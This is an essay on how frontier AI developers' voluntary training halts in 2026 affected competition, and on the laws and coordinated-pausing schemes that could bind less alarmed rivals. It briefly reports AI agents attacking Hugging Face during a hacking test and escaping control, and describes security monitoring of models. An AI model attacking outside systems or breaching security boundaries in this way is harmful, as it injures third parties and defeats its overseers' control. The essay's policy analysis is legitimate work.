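The industry was more united in its statements than in its actions. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, according to Nolan.

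The letter accepts much of the selection argument. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, an online summary of the letter and the debate around it, each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.

But signing the letter did not commit anyone to halt. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, stresses that the signatories asked for the ability to slow development later, while those who want a pause would stop now. This helped people with very different levels of fear agree. One signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. Another, the policy writer Dean Ball, thought things would probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence. He had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much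 faster than it was at the time.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the danger was now so great that it was irrational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to keep making models more capable, whatever the others did. He denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, and thought each person or laboratory that stopped would make it easier for the next to stop. Granovetter's model of riots describes a similar process, in which each person who joins makes others more willing to join. Irving was asking for someone to stop first. thezvi did not yet agree that stopping alone was rational, but was less sure of this than two weeks earlier.

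Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses. A commentator known as roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible success for the letter and added that next time the companies should act before anyone lost control of a model. The letter may have helped by showing managers how many of their staff were worried. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also had their own incidents, so it is hard to know whether they would have paused without it.

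In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. In terms of the earlier condition for a halt, d + s + e > T, he was asking rivals not to use a negative e as an excuse. But he also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, with independent evaluators inside each company to check.

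Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right", ANI reported. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay. Musk's response shows that a developer can endorse a slowdown without committing to one, since he praised an essay calling for slower progress but did not announce that xAI would slow down.

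According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee access they had promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator inside a company could confirm to its rivals that the company had stopped training.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay that announced the pretraining delay, Amodei (2026) calls for federal legislation and describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So even one of the executives most alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face did not think the danger was great enough to stop altogether.

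Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and thinks every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. It also calls for shared standards that would keep careful developers from falling behind. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI does not say who would check that developers followed the standards, or what would happen to one that did not.

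OpenAI also says in the statement that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it often makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in making its sacrifice sound large, and did not put a figure on it. But its uncertainty about its rivals fits the earlier example of two developers that would each halt if they expected the other to, and that uncertainty remained months after an accident that the whole industry had discussed.

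### How close this came to a shared halt

The halts of 2026 fell short on all four requirements for a shared halt: reach, timing, depth and duration.

After the agent incidents of 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have halted training, and Meta is known to have delayed a release. That was too few to end the competitive penalty for stopping. It looks like the earlier example in which companies A and B halt while C and D carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic may have learned more from the incidents than the others did, since they examined their own models' behavior closely. They were also among the developers that talked most about losing control of AI, so they may already have been closer to halting.

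The pauses came closest to coinciding in the summer, when OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's pause of several weeks may have overlapped, although the companies did not publish exact start dates. OpenAI seems to have been the only developer pausing in September. By November OpenAI had resumed training, and Anthropic delayed pretraining without a matching delay at OpenAI or Google.

It is better for companies to halt in turn than for only one to lose time. If OpenAI loses 11 days in September and Anthropic loses six weeks in the winter, the two delays partly offset each other in the competition between them. Both companies still lose ground to Google and any other developer that kept working throughout.

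The halts were also limited in scope, and no developer is known to have switched off a widely used product because of the incidents. OpenAI said in August that work on its customer-facing products would continue, and its September pause covered training, testing and internal use of its most capable models. Anthropic kept selling Claude. GPT-6.1 Astra was not yet on general sale, so no business had to replace it.

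The developers had a fairly good reason to keep their products running. The worst incidents happened in research and testing, where the agents had fewer restrictions, and shutting down ChatGPT would not have made OpenAI's test environment more secure. Airlines likewise kept flying other planes when regulators grounded the 737 MAX. But the developers halted only where they had few customers to lose, so the incidents do not show whether they would shut down a system that people depended on.

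The halts in research took money and time. Experts said OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI separately reported that the new security work was very costly and delayed frontier research. For a developer in a close race, the lost time probably mattered more than the money spent on computing.

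Most of the pauses in training lasted only days or weeks, far less than the grounding of the 737 MAX. But a week of delay matters more in AI than in aviation. If two developers are three months apart, an 11-day halt erases about an eighth of the lead, and a six-week delay erases nearly half. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for this reason. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowing that outsiders could verify, not just one-off decisions.

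Some of the changes may outlast the alarm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before the public can use it. Its monitoring system alerts staff to apparent breaches of critical security boundaries, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real breach within 30 minutes.

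These rules can stop a model even when nobody is especially alarmed, but they make every training run more expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A competitor that skips this monitoring saves that money all year, not just during a pause.

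## Whether developers that carried on in 2026 gained

If the selection argument is right, OpenAI and Anthropic should have lost customers, revenue, staff, investors or their technical lead to the developers that kept working in the second half of 2026. Google should have gained most, because it competes with them for the same customers and did not publicly halt any training. xAI and the leading Chinese developers should have gained too. Meta is harder to classify, since it delayed a release but did not publicly halt training.

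Google gained in November. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also growing fast, xAI showed little gain from carrying on, and the Chinese developers' gains began well before the halts.

### Technical rank

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many test results into an Intelligence Index. The table shows some leading scores from before and after November 18, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon.

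| Date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| September 7 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| September 29 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |
| November 18 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| November 18 | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI led the index although both had halted some training that summer. The November scores come from Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*, which took them from Google's launch material. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Neon came third overall, just behind unnamed "larger, slower models".

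Neon's lead over Opus 5.5 is small. Opus 5.5's own score differs by a point between September and November, and Webtekno reports that Opus 5.5 beat Neon on two tests of programming and computer work. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Artificial Analysis considered Neon only a slight advance on Google's previous model, Carbon.

But Google was releasing models quickly. Neon was its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, a period that began just after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The halts may have made it easier for Google to catch up, but they can't be the main reason it had four models ready. It announced the first, Argon, at the end of September, so it had probably begun work on Gemini 4 before the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining from November didn't affect Neon's rank, because a model Anthropic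 began training in November would not have been on sale that month.

Google may also have held back its strongest model. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* describes Argon as the strongest of the four models and says only selected organizations can use it. Free Press Journal instead reports that Neon replaces Argon and that Google recommends Carbon for the hardest projects. If Punto Informatico is right, Google made its November gains without selling its best model to most customers.

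The Chinese developers remained further behind. SiliconANGLE reported that in September Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and presented it as the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. That score was almost 12 points below Opus 5.5's.

### What customers bought

At the end of November, Google passed Anthropic in customer spending on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models through one account. Google received 51.5% of the two companies' combined spending there on November 29, up more than ten percentage points in a week, according to CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) dates the change to November 30 and notes that the figures cover one platform, not either company's total revenue.

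A three-point lead on one day shows very little. Many of Anthropic's customers are businesses, which may use less AI on a Sunday. Anthropic's direct sales through OpenRouter are also small. Undated estimates in Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* put them at $4.28 million a day, or about $1.6 billion a year, which is about 2% of the annual revenue Anthropic was on course for in October.

Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports that Google's share of its combined sales with Anthropic had been only about a quarter a month earlier. OpenRouter's head of insights thought Google had won customers mainly because its models performed well on difficult programming tasks, and that price mattered less. Still, Neon costs 25% less than Opus 5.5, and a promotion made Carbon even cheaper at the time. Large companies had not moved to Google to the same extent.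 Zonebourse cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to AI models, and Google 9%.

Vercel, a cloud company, runs a similar service for software already in use, and its figures cover the summer halts. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of customers' spending at 61% in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Vercel put the share at 65% in July, and it was 64% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Anthropic's summer pause in some of its training had no visible effect on its sales there.

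OpenAI did well on Vercel's service right after its August halts. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same price. TechCentral.ie reports that Astra took 7.7% of all spending on the service in its first 12 days, compared with 3.7% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's pause in training Astra's successors evidently didn't deter customers who wanted the new model.

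A third set of figures comes from Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for American businesses. In April, 34.4% of those businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). In October, spending on tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). OpenAI had been halted until October 1, and Anthropic had not publicly halted any training that month, so OpenAI's faster growth is the opposite of what the selection argument predicts.

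But Anthropic's own accounts show that its annualized revenue grew by about 14% in October. Ramp's customers are mostly American, and Ramp notes that 1% of them account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic in its data. The difference of 1.6 percentage points between the two companies is therefore too small to mean much.

The incidents did not frighten businesses away from AI in general. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the share of businesses paying for AI has risen steadily since ChatGPT appeared. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) puts the share in Ramp's data at 55.9% in September.

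### Chinese developers and xAI

Chinese developers gained many users in 2026, but the halts did not start this growth. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) analyzed a year of OpenRouter data and found that customers had been using more tokens from Chinese AI than from American AI since about March 19. By July the Chinese share was nearly two-thirds. The article attributes this to good models released at low prices by several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, whose V4 came out in late April.

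On Vercel's service, the share of tokens processed by open-weight models, many of them Chinese, rose from 29% in June to 56% in August. Some of that growth came during the halts, but it had begun in the spring, and even in August these models accounted for only 14% of spending. A developer that gives away its model or sells it very cheaply can gain much of the usage but little of the revenue needed to fund its next model.

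xAI, which released Grok 4.6 during OpenAI's August halt, started from a weak position. In July PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) called the previous Grok the best value on paper and still the worst choice for companies to build on, partly because xAI had so little to offer business customers. On OpenRouter, xAI had been the most used developer for three months in late 2025 and then dropped out of the top five. Meta, for its part, announced Ember, a model for managing agents, in November. There is little sign that either company's releases took customers from OpenAI or Anthropic. Premise 3 of the selection argument, that the business a halting company loses goes to those that carry on, seems to require a rival that customers already want to use.

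There is also little sign that customers changed supplier because of safety. Among Vercel's customers, nine in ten teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 cut back in August, and the most common replacement was Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token. In the spring, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian had listed Anthropic's main weaknesses as high prices, outages and customers' complaints about declining quality. According to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, United Airlines, eBay and other companies moved to block AI agents in November, but a block on all agents does not favor a careful developer over a careless one.

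### Revenue

Both companies that halted were earning far more by autumn than in spring. A run rate here is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue April to June | $11.6 billion | Stock market filing and press reports |
| Anthropic, revenue July to September | $17.0 billion | Filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic, run rate at end of July | over $65 billion | One unnamed source |
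| Anthropic, run rate on September 30 | $71 billion | Filing |
| Anthropic, run rate on October 31 | $81 billion | Filing |
| OpenAI, run rate in mid-August | over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI, run rate in late September | nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, revenue July to September | $10 billion | Newsletter |

The September figure for OpenAI that Axios reported is hard to reconcile with the $10 billion in revenue that Rike and Buchanan give for the whole quarter. That is a rate of $40 billion a year, so either OpenAI grew extremely fast in the last few weeks of the quarter or the two figures count different things.

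Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when it halted some training, after revenue had more than doubled in the second. It also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). But few companies can double their revenue every quarter for long, and the article attributes the pressure on profits to the cost of computing. The number of Anthropic customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 1,500 to 11,900 in the nine months to the end of September.

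Google is hard to compare with other developers because its AI sales are part of a much larger business. One estimate puts the annualized revenue of Antigravity, its programming tool, at $590 million, up nearly 65% in four weeks. That is still less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

### Investors and staff

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 18, at $83 each. It had planned to charge between $70 and $78, but investors wanted several times as many shares as were for sale. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has ever raised in an initial public offering, and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). About $79 billion of that money went to Anthropic itself. The investors knew that Anthropic had paused some training in the summer and that its chief executive wanted the industry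 to slow down, but they probably did not know that it would delay its next model.

Anthropic announced that delay on November 30, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, at $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) gives three possible reasons for the rise other than investors rewarding caution: funds that copy the MSCI stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, there were rumors of strong November sales, and investors expected news from Anthropic about encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) adds that the price had already been recovering for several days, and that shares in several computer security companies rose by 8% to 12% on the same Monday. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the delay as bad news for the shares.

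Even if Amodei's announcement caused the rise, investors may have liked the federal law he called for in the same essay because it would also slow Anthropic's rivals. At most, the share price suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do serious damage.

OpenAI's fundraising makes halting look less favorable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had postponed its share offering to deal with safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic therefore reached the stock market first. But on September 29, in the middle of OpenAI's 11-day pause in training, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. The sale was not complete, but the pause had evidently not made OpenAI lower its price.

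Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns 1.79 billion Anthropic shares, which gained about $26 billion in value on the day Anthropic announced the delay. Google also supplies some of the computing power that Anthropic has promised to buy. If customers moved from Claude to Gemini, Google would gain sales of its own models, but Alphabet could lose money on both its Anthropic shares and its computing business.

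There is little evidence on whether developers that carried on gained staff. One public resignation went against the selection argument's prediction that staff leave developers that fall behind. UA.News reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, quit in September and accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence. He left because he thought they were too reckless.

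### How large an effect to expect

At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI's revenue is about $109 million a day. If its 11-day pause delayed a new model by 11 days, and that model would have raised revenue by 20%, the delay would cost OpenAI about $240 million, or 2.4% of one quarter's revenue. The 20% is a guess, but the loss would be hard to notice in a business whose revenue can change by 14% in a month.

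The same calculation for Anthropic's six-week delay gives about $1.9 billion at its October run rate, or 2.3% of a year's revenue. Anthropic would lose that money in 2027, when the new model would otherwise have gone on sale, so the 2026 market figures could not include the loss.

Developers also choose when to halt. If they halt when it will harm them least, as Anthropic did in November, the halts we observe will look less damaging to the developer than one forced on a company at a bad moment.

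To isolate the effect of halting, a study would have to compare two developers whose sales had grown at about the same rate until one halted, and adjust for prices, test scores and release dates. The figures from Ramp, Vercel and OpenRouter include no such comparison. Making one would be difficult with so few developers, especially since the two that halted are each other's closest competitors. A customer who leaves OpenAI may well go to Anthropic, so some of the business lost by one halting company would move to the other.

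### Three readings of the evidence

The evidence from July to October best fits the view that the halts were too short and limited to bring a competitive penalty. Both companies kept selling their existing products. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's service stayed between 61% and 65% from June to August, and within days of OpenAI's August halt, Astra was selling well. The example above suggests that an 11-day delay should cost only a few percent of a quarter's revenue. If so, 2026 provides little evidence about what a six-month halt would do.

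Another view is that the market rewarded caution. The best evidence for this is that investors paid more than Anthropic had first asked after a summer in which it had publicly paused training, and that the shares rose sharply on the day of the November announcement. But customers seem to have chosen models for their price and performance. OpenAI's experience doesn't settle the question either, because any reward for its caution can't be separated from punishment for the attack on Hugging Face.

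The penalty may also be only beginning to appear. Google's share of the pair's sales on OpenRouter rose from a quarter to half in about a month, which shows how quickly some customers will leave for a better or cheaper model. Kharazian warned in the spring that in this industry "newcomers can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months". OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while Google was releasing its new models, and may have lost sales as a result.

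Delays may also be setting developers back further than they used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $70 billion on computing over the next 12 months, or about $8 billion every six weeks. During a short delay it can use those computers to serve customers or do smaller research, but a long delay would leave it paying for much more computing than it needed.

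Evidence from 2027 could separate these views. If the halts were too small to matter, Anthropic's next model should rank about as well as its predecessors did at launch, and longer halts should set developers back more than short ones. If the market rewards caution, developers that halt should gain most among customers with the most to lose from a rogue agent, such as banks and hospitals. Anthropic's shares should also do better than its rivals' if it extends the delay in January. If the penalty is still to come, Anthropic should lose business in the weeks when the delayed model would have been on sale. The selection argument depends on those losses lasting after the model is released.

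## Turning alarm into rules that bind the least alarmed

A long halt could still be expensive for the developers that stop, and fear alone may not keep their rivals halted too. In the earlier example of fading fear, D, the least alarmed of the four companies, resumed after a month. A law or an enforceable agreement could keep D halted longer if it is in place before the fear fades.

### How long alarm lasts

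In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which public concern rises and then fades. At first experts worry about a problem but the public does not. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who feel sure that society can solve the problem quickly. Next they learn how much money a solution would take and what benefits they would have to give up. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened by thinking about the problem, and others get bored. Finally the issue gets little attention, though interest occasionally revives.

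Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it did not directly harm most people, if its causes also benefited many people, and if it was not exciting enough to hold the public's attention. An AI accident would probably meet the first two conditions, because it might hurt a small part of the public while everyone else went on using AI. But Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most other problems, partly because people could blame a small group of rich companies. People could blame a similar group for an AI accident.

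Downs gave a few American examples but no measurements, and did not say how long each stage lasts. He also noticed that agencies and programs founded while people are alarmed usually survive after the public loses interest. Alarm may therefore need to last only long enough to create a regulator.

### From a disaster to a law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why some ideas become law when they do. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979 with people working on health and transportation in and around the US government. He concluded that three things develop largely independently: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work out, and political conditions such as the public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes possible when all three line up, and he called this an open policy window. The window may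 close within months because the event that opened it drops out of the news, officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or key people leave. Specialists therefore need to have a proposal ready before it opens.

In June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator like the FAA that could block the release of a dangerous model. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well.

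In September, Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was divided and major safety legislation seemed unlikely before a major incident. Democrats then won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that these victories and growing public concern have made a safety law more likely.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied which disasters change policy by comparing news coverage and congressional testimony on American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *After Disaster* (1997), he found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, because organized groups of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to promote measures they had already worked out. Hurricanes had few such advocates, so Congress talked mostly about relief.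 In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he found that laws passed after a disaster often contain much older ideas.

The *Exxon Valdez* is one of his clearest cases. Congress had argued for about 14 years over an oil spill law, largely about whether it should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act, which became law in August 1990, required new tankers to have double hulls and let states keep stricter liability rules. In a similar dispute now under way over AI, Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as thezvi quotes him, so that states could go further.

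Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, and it created the FAA two years after the Grand Canyon collision. But the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only three days after the plane's second crash, because it already had the power to do so. A government without such a power would probably still be debating a law when company D resumed work, unless a voluntary halt held in the meantime.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

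Biologists kept to a voluntary halt of this kind in 1974. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some feared that altered bacteria could escape and make people ill. That July, a group of leading American researchers headed by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to new antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied, although no accident had happened.

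In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, but to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines. A laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. The US government later also used its control over funding to pause gain-of-function research.

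The moratorium had several advantages over a halt in AI. It covered only certain experiments, and the letter called for the meeting that would decide what came next, so nobody was giving up the work indefinitely. The people who asked for it were among those with the most to lose from it. Few laboratories could do the experiments. Scientists get credit by publishing, so they had little reason to continue in secret, whereas an AI developer can sell a model without disclosing how it was trained.

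Commercial competition put more strain on the later guidelines, as several teams raced to make insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed what they had made. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to use human DNA had to work in a high-security laboratory in Britain to meet the American rules. The startup Genentech won the race by making the gene chemically, which the guidelines did not restrict. This method avoided much of the feared danger, so Genentech was more like Airbus during the 737 MAX grounding than like a holdout. Still, the NIH had little power over a company that did not need its money.

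### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's voluntary response to the Bhopal disaster was less successful. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in the Indian city and killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American trade association made participation in a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and the safe handling of chemicals, but at first the program had no compulsory outside inspections or explicit penalties.

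Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions each plant had to report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared the total with that expected for a plant of its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than nonmembers.

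The study cannot prove that membership slowed anyone down, because members differed from nonmembers to begin with. But it found no sign that the promises helped, and it suggests that some companies joined for the reputation without doing the work. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, by contrast, inspected its members and could make it hard for them to get insurance.

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents, its original purpose. The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. AI developers might similarly keep voluntary promises to prevent failures that would hurt their own business, but neglect dangers that fall mainly on other people.

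### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a way for AI developers to arrange a shared halt before anyone is alarmed. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
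3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they meet a safety standard, which may be stricter than the one the model failed.

Under this scheme, a company halts because another company's model failed a test, even if it isn't worried about its own model. The rule replaces the condition d + s + e > T, in which each company judges the danger for itself. But each company's reading of the danger, e, could still matter when deciding which models are similar. Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of "similar" to later research, and company D would have a strong incentive to argue that its model was different.

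They describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who makes developers halt | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor, under its contract with each developer | The auditor |
| Law | A regulator | The regulator |

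Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is the best realistic option for now and that governments should eventually make halts compulsory. A developer can break a contract and pay the penalty. To deter that, the penalty would have to be larger than what the developer gains by carrying on, and that gain is greatest when its rivals have all halted.

Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel, and both Article 101 of the EU's main treaty and Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibit agreements that restrict competition. American courts may not accept public safety as a defense. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could commit to halting independently, without discussing it, or have an auditor tell each of them about a failed test. They also advise developers not to retaliate against a company that stays out, but this removes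 one of the few ways developers could pressure a holdout themselves.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would spend the coming months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American. A law requiring each company to halt would remove most of the legal risk of coordinating, because the companies would not be making an agreement with each other.

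Someone also has to check that developers comply. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined, for example, was not the version OpenAI released. An auditor could detect such a difference by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. Showing that a developer is not training any model is harder. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblowers, inspectors with a right to see documents, and cloud companies that cut off computing power during a halt. The last measure would not stop a developer such as Google, which owns its data centers.

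A developer might also fake a failed test, either to hold back its rivals if it is leading or to catch up if it is behind. The tests themselves can be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett compare some to gain-of-function research, because testers try to bring out the behavior they fear. Three years after their paper, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

### Laws and proposals in December 2026

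Few of the measures that exist or are under discussion could stop a holdout.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a holdout? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed federal law | Outline only | Yes, in the United States |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill in Congress | Yes, in the United States, but only from building superintelligence |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Outline only | Not without an enforcer |
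| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Passed | No, they mainly require disclosure |
| EU AI Act | In force | It could stop sales in the EU, but not training elsewhere |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in September | No |

The best-known part of Amodei's proposal is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend this period. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes an exception for safety work. The rule would apply to every frontier developer, whether or not it was worried. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow longer over time.

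In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these rules would gain. The table shows the median delay.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
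| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

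The waiting period would not halt training or releases, so the part of Amodei's plan that would stop a holdout is the proposed power to block them. He would have an agency set capability thresholds that developers could pass only with better safeguards. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and doubts that regulators can avoid disputed judgments about whether a model is safe enough. A limit on computing power would give the least alarmed developer less to argue about. thezvi makes the related criticism that a company could meet the formal requirements of a risk assessment without making anything safer.

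Some critics think Anthropic wants rules mainly to hold back its competitors. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of exploiting fear to do this. It also reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026. A law that protects careful companies from careless ones can also protect large companies from small ones. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, which partly answers the criticism.

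Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their ban would bind every American developer, but a developer could do a lot of dangerous work before anyone agreed that its system was superintelligent.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to agree on a series of capability limits, and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Developers would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But developers calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not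 say where the first limit should be. With no agreed limit and nobody to enforce one, the proposal would not stop a developer that refused to take part.

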